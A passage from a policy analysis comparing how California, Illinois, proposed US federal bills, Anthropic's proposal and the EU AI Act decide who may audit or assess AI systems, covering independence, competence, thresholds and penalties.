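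Designation permits nothing that was forbidden before. No company has to hire an IVO in order to develop or use AI in California, and an organization without the designation may do the same assessments. SB 813 does not even forbid others to call themselves an "independent verification organization", though falsely claiming state approval would presumably be unlawful for other reasons. The designation thus restricts neither a practice nor a title. It is closest to certification, but without the protected title that usually comes with it. (A draft federal law would give licensed IVOs work that developers must buy.)

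Under the two laws, California will examine an auditor's expertise for work that anyone may do but, oddly, not for the work it restricts.

Designation may still have value in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit's use of a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An early draft would have made certification by a state-approved private body an affirmative defense, which can defeat a claim even if the harm occurred. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Each change gave developers less reason to buy an assessment, but also made a careless assessment less likely to protect them.

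### The two levels that disappeared

SB 813 came closer to a tiered system in the summer of 2026. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the July 1 version of the bill, describes a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced standard for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. Ordinary auditors would have applied the minimum standard, and IVOs, which the committee called "effectively super-auditors", would have applied the advanced one. The legislature removed both standards in August.

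| Provision | July 2026 bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | New seven-member commission | Government Operations Agency, with working groups |
| Standards for AI systems | Minimum and advanced | None of its own |
| What an IVO is expert in | Whether a system substantially exceeds the minimum | The risks of a system and how to measure them |
| Weight of an audit in court | Relevant, not conclusive | Relevant, not conclusive |

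Some coverage missed the change. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reported that the law creates the commission.

The July version ranked auditors by how demanding a standard they could apply. The developer of a small, harmless system could have sought the advanced assessment while the developer of a dangerous one declined it, so even this version was not much like Japan's grades of architect.

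### Four kinds of work under the two laws

| Engagement | Is it a covered AI audit? | Who may do it from 2029? |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit that a state law requires | Yes | Registered auditors |
| Voluntary test for dangerous capabilities | Probably not | Anyone |
| Academic study of how chatbots behave | No | Anyone |
| IVO's assessment of a model's risks | Only if it also assesses controls needed for legal compliance | Anyone, unless it is a covered audit |

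SB 1119, a companion chatbot bill that the legislature passed in the same session, requires independent audits of chatbots that children and teenagers use. An auditor checking whether an operator has the age checks and parental controls that the bill demands would be assessing controls needed to comply with state law. The auditor would therefore have to be registered, even if the chatbot's model is simple, unless the clause on earlier laws exempts the work.

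Voluntary testing already happens on a large scale. Anthropic, for example, is giving a team from METR employee-like access to evaluate the safety of its systems. If the team tested whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, nobody would have to register, however dangerous the model was, because the team would be measuring what the model can do. But if Anthropic also asked METR to check whether the company had run every test promised in its published framework, that part of the job would probably be a covered audit because of SB 53. The people, the model and much of the evidence could be the same.

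A university team that tests public chatbots for racial bias and publishes the results is further outside the law's scope. It has no client, and it studies the chatbots' behavior rather than a company's controls. A study that used public documents to judge whether developers comply with SB 53 would be harder to classify, because AB 1405 does not define "audit".

An IVO's risk assessment need not be connected to any legal duty. SB 813 specifically provides that an IVO doesn't have to do compliance audits. This fits poorly with the bill's definitions, under which every IVO is an AI auditor and every AI auditor conducts covered audits. An IVO that chose to do compliance audits would need to register under AB 1405 from 2029, like anyone else.

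So California reserves work for registered auditors based on the work's legal purpose. The law has no exemption for small systems like the one that lets unlicensed people design houses of up to two stories. A small company that wants an outside check of its chatbot's legal controls must hire a registered auditor, but unregistered people can still run the most consequential safety tests.

This approach has some merit. People may rely on a compliance audit in court or before a regulator, so it makes sense to know who performed it and whether they were independent. The purpose of an engagement is also usually stated in the contract, which makes it easier to establish than a model's capability, which nobody can determine from a document. And the reserved work will grow whenever the state adds new duties for AI developers, without any change to AB 1405. If California required controls against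 biological misuse, for example, audits of those controls would be covered.

Newsom may also have been unlikely to accept a cutoff based on size. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that he vetoed a broader frontier AI bill in 2024, objecting that it set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the system was used in a high-risk setting.

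### The case against the laws

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. In a letter on SB 813 a day after the August amendments (Business Software Alliance (2026)), it welcomed the changes but still opposed the bill. It argued that the state was creating a class of approved assessors before deciding which uses of AI need an outside audit or what such an audit should evaluate.

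SB 53 and a 2025 law on companion chatbots both lost their audit requirements before they passed, and as of July 2026 no California law required an independent AI audit. In a 2025 letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other business groups called the existing AI auditing system "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors with certified credentials, clear standards and consequences for misconduct. In its analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took this to mean that audit requirements were failing because nobody had settled who was fit to perform the audits.

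If mandatory audits and qualified auditors each have to wait for the other, neither will ever exist, so the sponsors had good reason to start with one of them. But the committee probably read too much into the business groups' letter. Their members may dislike mandatory audits for other reasons, such as cost, and several kept objecting when the legislature offered a framework for auditors.

The Business Software Alliance's complaint about competence is harder to answer, because SB 813 does not require an IVO to have a minimum amount of experience, a record of similar work, accreditation from a recognized body or independently validated methods. The state's approval could therefore lend credibility to organizations of very different quality. The Alliance for Secure AI, which supported the July bill, argued that technical requirements written into a statute could become obsolete before they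 took effect. That is a good reason to let an agency choose the benchmarks, but a weaker reason to omit an experience requirement, which would go out of date much more slowly. The competence complaint applies more strongly to AB 1405, though the law's defenders could reply that a registry only needs to make auditors known and answerable.

The association also wanted California to use international standards and accreditation. The final law requires the agency to align its criteria with existing ones "to the extent practicable", which leaves it free to depart from them. People disagree about how settled the standards for AI auditing are.

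On lawsuits, the association pointed out that the meaning of an "identified" standard is unclear. SB 813 has working groups help identify standards but doesn't specify who makes the final decision, or how a court should tell whether a standard applies to the system in question. Companies might buy audits just to protect themselves in court, which would make the voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. Under the law, failure to comply with a standard cannot create liability by itself. The association wanted the same protection for companies that had no audit, but did not get it. Some pressure to get an audit may benefit the public, since the scheme gives developers few other reasons to take part.

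The association instead proposed that companies developing or deploying high-risk AI adopt risk management programs and assess the impact of their own systems. Both measures are useful, but they leave companies to check themselves.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the July version of SB 813 unless the legislature amended it. It argued that no seven-person commission could have the expertise to oversee AI standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field. The legislature removed the proposed commission from the bill. This formally answered the objection, but the Government Operations Agency will still need some of the same expertise for its narrower job. It must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

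The Chamber also asked whether the commission's standards would go through California's normal rulemaking process, with public notice and comment. AB 1405 refers to that process for its own regulations. SB 813 still does not mention the process, though it requires the agency to consult and to publish its criteria.

TechNet, a technology trade group, warned of conflicting state rules. Ohio was considering its own independent verification organizations (IVOs) and Connecticut a pilot program, while the California legislature was separately negotiating audits for companion chatbots. Removing the advanced safety standard reduced the risk of conflict, because California no longer has its own definition of an AI system that exceeds the minimum. Companies may still face different rules in each state on who can audit them.

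The bill's supporters put more weight on the lack of federal action. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office quotes him as saying that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organization, called the two bills complementary and the framework durable. The objections had persuaded few legislators by August 30, when the Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*.

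### OpenAI and Anthropic

Two of the companies with the most at stake supported both bills. OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them, although the Business Software Alliance lists it as a member. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the company would prefer the federal government to require technical assessments, with consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Until then, he added, California could help set the rules. OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills it now backed earlier, and Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

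Unlike California's AB 1405, OpenAI's preferred federal rules would also apply only to the handful of laboratories building the most capable systems. Lehane wants duties that depend on capability and leave out startups and small developers.

Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic endorsed the bills in August. Anthropic's own proposals, which the committee quotes at length, go well beyond the bills. In June 2026 it published a framework that would require developers of advanced AI to engage a qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would see an unredacted version of the developer's latest risk report, have access to its most capable models, and publish a review. Anthropic also suggested that governments explore "a licensing system to qualify evaluators" and provide public or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer, but California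 adopted neither idea.

The California laws that the companies supported place few demands on them, since SB 813 expressly requires nothing of developers and AB 1405 regulates the auditors. Both companies also backed the Illinois bill that makes yearly audits mandatory, so their support is not limited to audits they can refuse.

Even people who favor the California laws think they leave much undone. Two months after the signing, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, found that California would still need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI. On December 7, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reported on a proposed Assure Act that would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models. If the act passes, auditors on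 the registry could have mandatory audits to perform, and checks of a developer's compliance with the act would probably count as covered AI audits.

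## Illinois and a draft federal law: audits triggered by compute and revenue

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers. It does not license or register the people who perform them. Two months later, California enacted AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors and restricts who may perform certain audits, but does not require any developer to be audited.

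Every building has a designer, so building laws usually only need to settle which designers qualify. An AI developer can operate without an auditor, so lawmakers must decide both which developers need an audit and who may perform it. Illinois law is precise about which developers need an audit but vague about who may perform it. Members of Congress have proposed a federal license that would set much firmer limits on who may audit.

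### An audit every year from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of any "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. California and New York use essentially the same thresholds in their frontier AI laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), but neither law requires an audit.

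From January 1, 2028, these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or a model evading control. The yearly audits start on the same date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

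The Illinois audit covers only the Act's section on frameworks, transparency reports and honest statements about risk. It does not cover the separate duties to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers. Law firms have described it more broadly as an audit of compliance with the Act, for example in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

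The audit is mostly what Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as cybersecurity and the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the developer decides what to promise on each.

The developer must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of its published documents. But the developer may ban copying, restrict note-taking and make the auditor read documents on its premises. These precautions make sense for files that could help someone steal a model. They also leave less evidence for anyone who later checks the auditor's work. Japanese investigators, by contrast, could recheck Aneha's buildings from his calculations.

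The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real authority
- the names of everyone who worked on the audit
- any conflicts of interest, and how the auditor manages them
- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed
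- the signature of the lead auditor, certifying the results

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to Illinois's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions but must explain them, and even the state officials have no clear right to the full version. Under California's AB 1405, by contrast, the client can keep the report to itself.

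The lead auditor's signature is the Act's closest equivalent to an architect's stamp. It makes one named person answerable, but that person has no license to lose, and the Act sets no penalty for an auditor who certifies a false or careless report.

Only developers face penalties. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a court counted each missed audit as one violation, a developer that skipped three years of audits would risk at most $7 million, or 1.4% of one year's revenue for the smallest company covered. The embarrassment of having no report to publish may well matter more to such a company than the fine.

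### Competence without a license

The Act has four main requirements for the auditor:

- It must be a third party.
- It must possess "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- Neither it nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.
- Its payment may not depend on the results.

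It must also conduct the audit according to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

The competence test depends on whom a firm has hired. A large accounting firm could probably meet it by engaging a few specialists. An expert who has always worked alone might fail it if it is read literally. The test does not specify how many experts a firm needs, or what they must know about biology, cybersecurity or any other field.

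The developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is competent. If it chooses an incompetent auditor, the Attorney General could argue in court that it did not obtain the audit the law requires. This resembles England's rule that clients must check the competence of the designers they hire, and it has the same flexibility. But a developer that wants a lenient audit has little reason to look hard for weaknesses in the auditor.

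Illinois's independence rules are looser than California's. The Illinois Act bars financial interests, but it does not forbid auditors from evaluating their own earlier work or negotiating for a job with the developer during the audit. The audit report must disclose such conflicts. A developer whose frameworks must comply with both states' laws might want a single audit for both, and from 2029 the auditor would then probably have to register in California and meet its stricter rules.

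Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because few have audit experience, institutional independence and knowledge of AI safety. The firm suggests that companies with experience in cybersecurity or algorithmic auditing might build the expertise they lack before 2028. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before audits become mandatory, which would also give new auditors some practice.

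### Standards that only partly exist

The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from financial auditing, where it refers to rules that accountants have developed over decades. Frontier AI auditing has no comparable rules. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), the company's proposals for government, says that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist and recommends that governments help develop standards for evaluators.

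Existing assurance standards cover how to plan an audit, collect and document evidence, and remain objective. An auditor could use them to check whether a developer ran every test it had promised to run before releasing a model, because the developer's promises define what to check. They would be much less useful for judging whether the tests were hard enough to reveal a dangerous capability. The Act mostly requires the first kind of judgment, so its standards clause is workable, though a court would have trouble using it to identify a technically poor audit.

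A federal bill introduced two weeks after the Act became law copies the sentence about auditors almost word for word but replaces "standards" with "approaches, best practices, frameworks, and methods". It makes a similar change where Illinois tells developers to draw on national and international standards. The most likely explanation is that the drafters doubted that settled standards existed.

### Three developers and two thresholds

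Suppose a company has trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and had revenue of $8 billion last year. It is above both thresholds, so it needs a framework and an audit every year.

A second company has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, using money from investors, but had only $60 million in revenue. Because the model is above the compute threshold, the company must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need a framework or an audit. The Act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so it is unclear what would happen if this company ignored the duties it does have. If its revenue passed $500 million the following year, the audit duty would apply to the same model, even if the model's capabilities had not changed.

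The third company is a conglomerate with $40 billion in revenue. Its largest model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the compute threshold, so the company is not a frontier developer, regardless of its revenue.

The conglomerate could still cross the threshold without training a new model. The Act counts the original training together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If the company used another 2 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶, and the company would need an audit. This works somewhat like California's rule that counts the homes already on a lot. But the Act does not add up compute across separate models, so a company could train five models at 9 × 10²⁵ operations each without needing an audit.

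A revenue threshold limits costs for small companies, but revenue measures ability to pay, not danger. How well compute tracks danger is a separate problem. Neither threshold affects who may audit a company, so a firm that qualifies to audit the smallest company covered in Illinois also qualifies to audit the largest.

### A federal license for verifiers

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, said the draft would dramatically expand the Illinois idea of independent audits. Developers would need two audits a year, and only government-licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) could perform them.

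The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that already tests some models before release, would issue the license. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the center would have $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and could charge fees to IVOs and large developers. The center could revoke a license if an IVO lost its independence, used obsolete methods or broke the rules.

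Every frontier developer with revenue above $500 million would have to retain an IVO. The IVO would do a compliance review and an adequacy review of the company's framework, and report to the center.

Unlike California's designation of IVOs, this would be a true license, because a developer could not meet its legal duty with an unlicensed auditor. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, probably including the Illinois audit duty.

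### A second tier appears

On July 23 the same two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill turns the draft's plans for frontier AI into legislative text but no longer reserves all the mandatory work for license holders, an important change for the comparison with architects.

| Class of developer | Revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months | Required outside check | Who may do it |
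|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Yearly audit of whether it follows its framework | Any competent, financially independent third party |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | The yearly audit, plus an assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months | Licensed IVOs for the assessment |

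The class also requires a model above 10²⁶ operations. AI spending includes money for training, security and evaluation as well as research.

Of these AI schemes, this one comes closest to the architects' arrangement, in which unlicensed people may do the lesser work and the rest requires a license. But the limit on unlicensed work depends on the developer's revenue and on which question the auditor answers, so a company with a very dangerous model and $4 billion in revenue could use unlicensed auditors for everything the law required.

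An organization would get its license by submitting a plan rather than passing an exam. The plan would describe the organization's tests and methods, how it would keep them current, how it would prescribe and check corrections, its subcontractors, and its staff's technical qualifications. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who replaces the center as licensor in this version, would have to find every element of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks could advise on granting and revoking licenses.

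An IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists but would stay fully responsible for the result, much as a California architect can stamp plans that a drafter prepared under the architect's control. In each report, the IVO's lead partner would certify that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts and that the report left out nothing material. The report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over a finished report before officials saw it.

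The bill accounts for the supply of auditors more carefully than Illinois does. The duty to hire an IVO begins one year after the government first licenses one that has room for a client, so it never begins if no organization qualifies. But a single qualifying organization is enough to start that one-year period for every very large developer, and that organization might have to assess companies that compete with each other.

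The assessment itself may be the hardest part. Under the bill, risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an IVO might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of helping a terrorist. A building inspector checks a tower against a code and never has to decide whether the housing is worth the risk of fire. A licensing board can test whether someone knows how to measure a model's ability to help make a pathogen, but it is harder to see what exam or plan would show that someone is competent to weigh that risk against the model's benefits.

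King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill for its flexibility in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. King argues that capabilities and best practices change too quickly for detailed technical standards in a statute, and that it is better to license organizations to judge each developer's framework. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, adds that competing verifiers could improve their methods while the government removed those whose work proved inadequate.

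This argument depends heavily on the government noticing bad work. A very large developer would still choose its own IVO, and Japanese building checkers who competed for clients on price and speed missed forged calculations. The bill partly addresses this by letting the Under Secretary order a new assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings. Without such checks, a lenient verifier might do well for years, because catastrophes are rare.

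An IVO could lose its license if a model it had verified posed an unacceptable risk, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This rule gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems, but it may also encourage long, defensive reports that list every conceivable weakness.

The threat of lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs to be careful. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed, except where its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Few organizations could survive a judgment for a billion-dollar disaster, so some protection may be necessary to attract any applicants. But the immunity would also cover ordinary carelessness, leaving license revocation as almost the only sanction for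 it.

Developers would face heavier penalties than in Illinois, up to $1 million per day of violation. A developer that went a full year without a required audit could owe $365 million.

### A bill stuck in committee

Neither the June draft nor the bill had become law by early December 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reported in June that many observers expected the draft to fail because of opposition from some companies and members of Congress. Also in June, the House science committee advanced one part of the plan by approving a separate bill to establish the federal center in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

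In September 2026, the FRONTIER Act was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). That month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Smith (2026) argues in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the November midterm elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

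A developer will be able to comply with the Illinois Act by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency agency has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's, so a federal law that required only transparency would not replace the Illinois audit.

### Anthropic's proposal on evaluators

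Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would include a well-funded company with few customers. The table is based on the assumption that the startup earned $90 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI, including $1.2 billion on research last year, and that the other two companies spent much more.

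| Developer | Illinois Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, $8 billion in revenue | Yearly audit | Two IVO audits a year | Yearly audit and IVO assessments | Independent evaluation |
| Large model, $60 million in revenue | None | None | Yearly audit | Independent evaluation |
| Model just under 10²⁶, $40 billion in revenue | None | None | None | Independent evaluation |

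Anthropic expects that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and would later consider a threshold based on capability. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let officials raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it.

Anthropic is less definite about who may evaluate. It suggests "exploring" a license and offers three alternatives for judging evaluators' qualifications: published standards, a rating system or case-by-case review by an agency. Whichever a government chose, it could treat an evaluation by someone unqualified or with a conflict of interest as a violation by the developer. Under one of the framework's enforcement options, the agency could then fine the developer or block its next models until it corrected the violation.

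The most useful idea is a way to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the least demanding evaluator. Agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as how rigorously they explain their reasoning in public, then randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, especially in high-stakes cases. A license by itself sets only a minimum standard, so a developer could still pick the most lenient license holder. Random assignment would remove that choice, which England's building control panel also wants to take away from builders. Anthropic also suggests that a government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself, which would make licensing private evaluators less important.

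Anthropic's proposal would start the evaluations within six months of a law's passage, probably before a licensing system was ready. The FRONTIER Act would start its licensed assessments only after the first license was issued. Anthropic's approach would get outsiders into the companies sooner and give regulators evaluations to learn from before they decided what a license should require. But until licensing began, the evaluators would not have passed any official test, as is already true of those who do the voluntary evaluations that developers commission.

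## The European Union: outside assessment required by use

The European Union's AI Act, which lawmakers passed in 2024 and amended in July 2026, will require an outside assessment of some AI systems before companies sell or use them. Whether a system needs one depends on its use, not on training compute or revenue, much as Spain reserves work on homes and hospitals for architects. Only a notified body, an organization approved by a member state, may do the assessment. But for most of the uses that the Act treats as high-risk, the developer does the check itself.

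### How the Act assigns the checker

An AI system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a product such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires a third party to assess that product.

Article 43 of the Act then determines who does the check. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's national accreditation body, map the routes in detail in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. The table simplifies these routes and gives the dates as amended.

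| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote identification or emotion recognition | A notified body, or the provider if it fully applies harmonized standards | December 2, 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring and education | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | Usually a notified body, under the product's own rules | August 2, 2028 |

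The provider is the company that develops the system, or has someone develop it, and sells it under its own name. Harmonized standards are technical standards written at the EU's request. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

The rules were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market when the rules start can generally stay there without an assessment until their design changes significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 might therefore never need the assessment required of an identical tool launched a month later.

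### A hiring tool

No outsider has to examine software that ranks job applicants before employers start using it. The company that sells it must use the procedure in Annex VI, called internal control. The company verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and that its technical documentation shows compliance on subjects such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. It also confirms that it developed the software as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database.

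The company can't choose a notified body instead of internal control. It may hire an auditor for its own reassurance, but it must still carry out internal control. *Notification*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the impression that every high-risk system needs a notified body, but hiring tools don't.

A provider can also conclude that its tool is not high-risk. The Act makes an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. Software that only converts résumés into a common format might qualify, but software that ranks applicants by profiling them would not, because the Act always treats profiling in a listed use as high-risk. The provider makes this judgment itself, writes down its reasons and registers the system. A national authority can ask to see the reasons. In California, by contrast, a building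 official sees the plans of an exempt house before construction and can dispute the exemption.

### A remote biometric identification system

A company might sell a system that compares faces in a stadium crowd with photographs of banned fans, in a country whose law allows this. The system is remote biometric identification because it searches for particular people among many. The category excludes a gate that only confirms that a traveler matches a passport.

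If the company fully applies harmonized standards (or substitute specifications from the European Commission), it can choose between internal control and a notified body. Otherwise it must use a notified body. According to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonized standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

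If the rules applied today, the company would therefore need a notified body. But if the remaining standards arrive by December 2027, every biometrics provider that follows them in full will be able to check its own system. The only outside assessment the Act requires for a listed use could then become optional in most cases.

Under Annex VII, a notified body audits the company's quality management system and examines the technical documentation, and it can inspect the training and test data. It can demand further tests or run its own. If these checks are not enough, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. California's AB 1405 gives its auditors none of these powers. A biometric system's certificate lasts up to four years, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

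The provider normally chooses and pays its notified body, and Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticized this contractual relationship. One exception is for systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, where a public authority acts as the notified body. The July 2026 amendment adds a second exception, mainly for companies that build a biometric system on their own general-purpose model or run it inside a very large online platform.

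These companies will apply to the Commission, which will assign the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. The company will still pay the body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the assignment at once if the body does the work badly. This seems to stop the company from choosing its own assessor, though only for a few systems. England's building control panel wants to do the same for builders.

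### AI inside regulated products

The AI Act uses older product safety laws to determine which AI in products is high-risk. If the safety law covering a product doesn't require a third-party assessment, the AI inside it is not high-risk under this route, even if it performs a safety function. Jacobs and colleagues object that adding AI can itself make a product more dangerous, and that the older risk classes don't take this into account.

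Under EU medical device law, software that informs a diagnosis or treatment belongs to the highest risk class if a wrong decision could kill the patient. But the same law exempts most custom-made devices from third-party assessment, so AI software made for one patient can fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. Japan's size limits similarly fail to cover small wooden houses with unusual structures.

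Jacobs and colleagues also found that some product procedures never audit the manufacturer's quality management system, whereas both of the AI Act's own procedures assess it. The amendment, which came after they completed their paper, now requires that assessment for high-risk AI in these products too, but it doesn't resolve the classification problem.

High-risk systems do not always need assessment by a notified body. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonized standards, and the amended Act preserves that option as long as the standards also cover all the AI requirements. Machinery is no longer part of this system. The Commission will instead add AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

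### How an organization becomes a notified body

An organization applies to the notifying authority in its own country. It usually submits a certificate from the national accreditation body confirming that it meets the Act's requirements. According to SpringLex, an applicant without a certificate has to supply all the documents needed to verify its compliance. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object, or two months if there is no certificate.

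The Act's main requirements, in Article 31, are:

- **Independence.** The body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It and its assessors may not help design, market or use high-risk AI systems, or offer consulting that conflicts with their independence.
- **Competence.** It must always have enough technical, legal and scientific staff with experience of the relevant kinds of AI. It also needs enough expertise of its own to judge the work of any subcontractor.
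- **Insurance.** It must carry liability insurance unless the member state assumes the liability or does the assessments itself.
- **Security.** It must meet suitable cybersecurity requirements and keep what it learns confidential.

The insurance rule goes further than California's two laws and the Illinois Act, which require no insurance of auditors.

Each body may assess only the types of system that its designation names. The July 2026 amendment created a list of codes for these types. One set of codes describes the use or product, with separate codes for remote biometric identification, biometric categorization and emotion recognition. Another set describes the technology, such as image and video processing or audio processing. A body assessing the stadium system would presumably need the codes for remote biometric identification and for image and video processing.

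The EU codes resemble England's categories for building inspectors, but they do not rank systems by difficulty. A single code covers all generative AI, so a body approved for it could assess a simple system or one built on the most advanced model. AI agents, which act with some autonomy, share a code with other "emerging" technologies.

If a notified body stops meeting the requirements or neglects its duties, the authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. The Commission can also do this if the member state fails to act. Properly issued certificates can remain valid for nine months after a withdrawal, as long as a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. Without this rule, withdrawing one body's designation could force many sound systems off the market.

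Designation is effectively a license, since only designated bodies may do these assessments, but it belongs to an organization. The Act doesn't provide for a register of individual assessors, so an assessor whose carelessness led one body to lose its designation could move to another. A California architect who loses a license can't regain it by changing firms.

Notified bodies have been slow to emerge. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that, a week before the August 2025 deadline, most member states were behind schedule in naming their authorities. In March 2026, BSI (2026), a British standards and certification company, announced that the Dutch accreditation council had temporarily accredited it for biometric AI. DEKRA, a German testing company accredited by the same council, describes itself as the first laboratory accredited under the Act. Accreditation alone does not allow either company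 to issue certificates under the Act, because a member state must still notify it.

For AI in products, the EU is relying on organizations that already assess products such as medical devices and lifts. They may also assess the AI if their existing approval covered certain requirements on independence and competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by January 28, 2028. According to the amendment's preamble, this permission lasts 18 months from July 2026, which would mean it expires about six months before the product rules begin. The article itself sets only the application deadline, so an organization could probably continue while its application was pending.

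### The standard for auditors of AI management

ISO/IEC 42006, the 2025 standard for organizations that audit AI management systems, has a limited role here. It adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. An organization accredited under ISO/IEC 42006 can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Certification is voluntary, and auditors may offer their services without accreditation.

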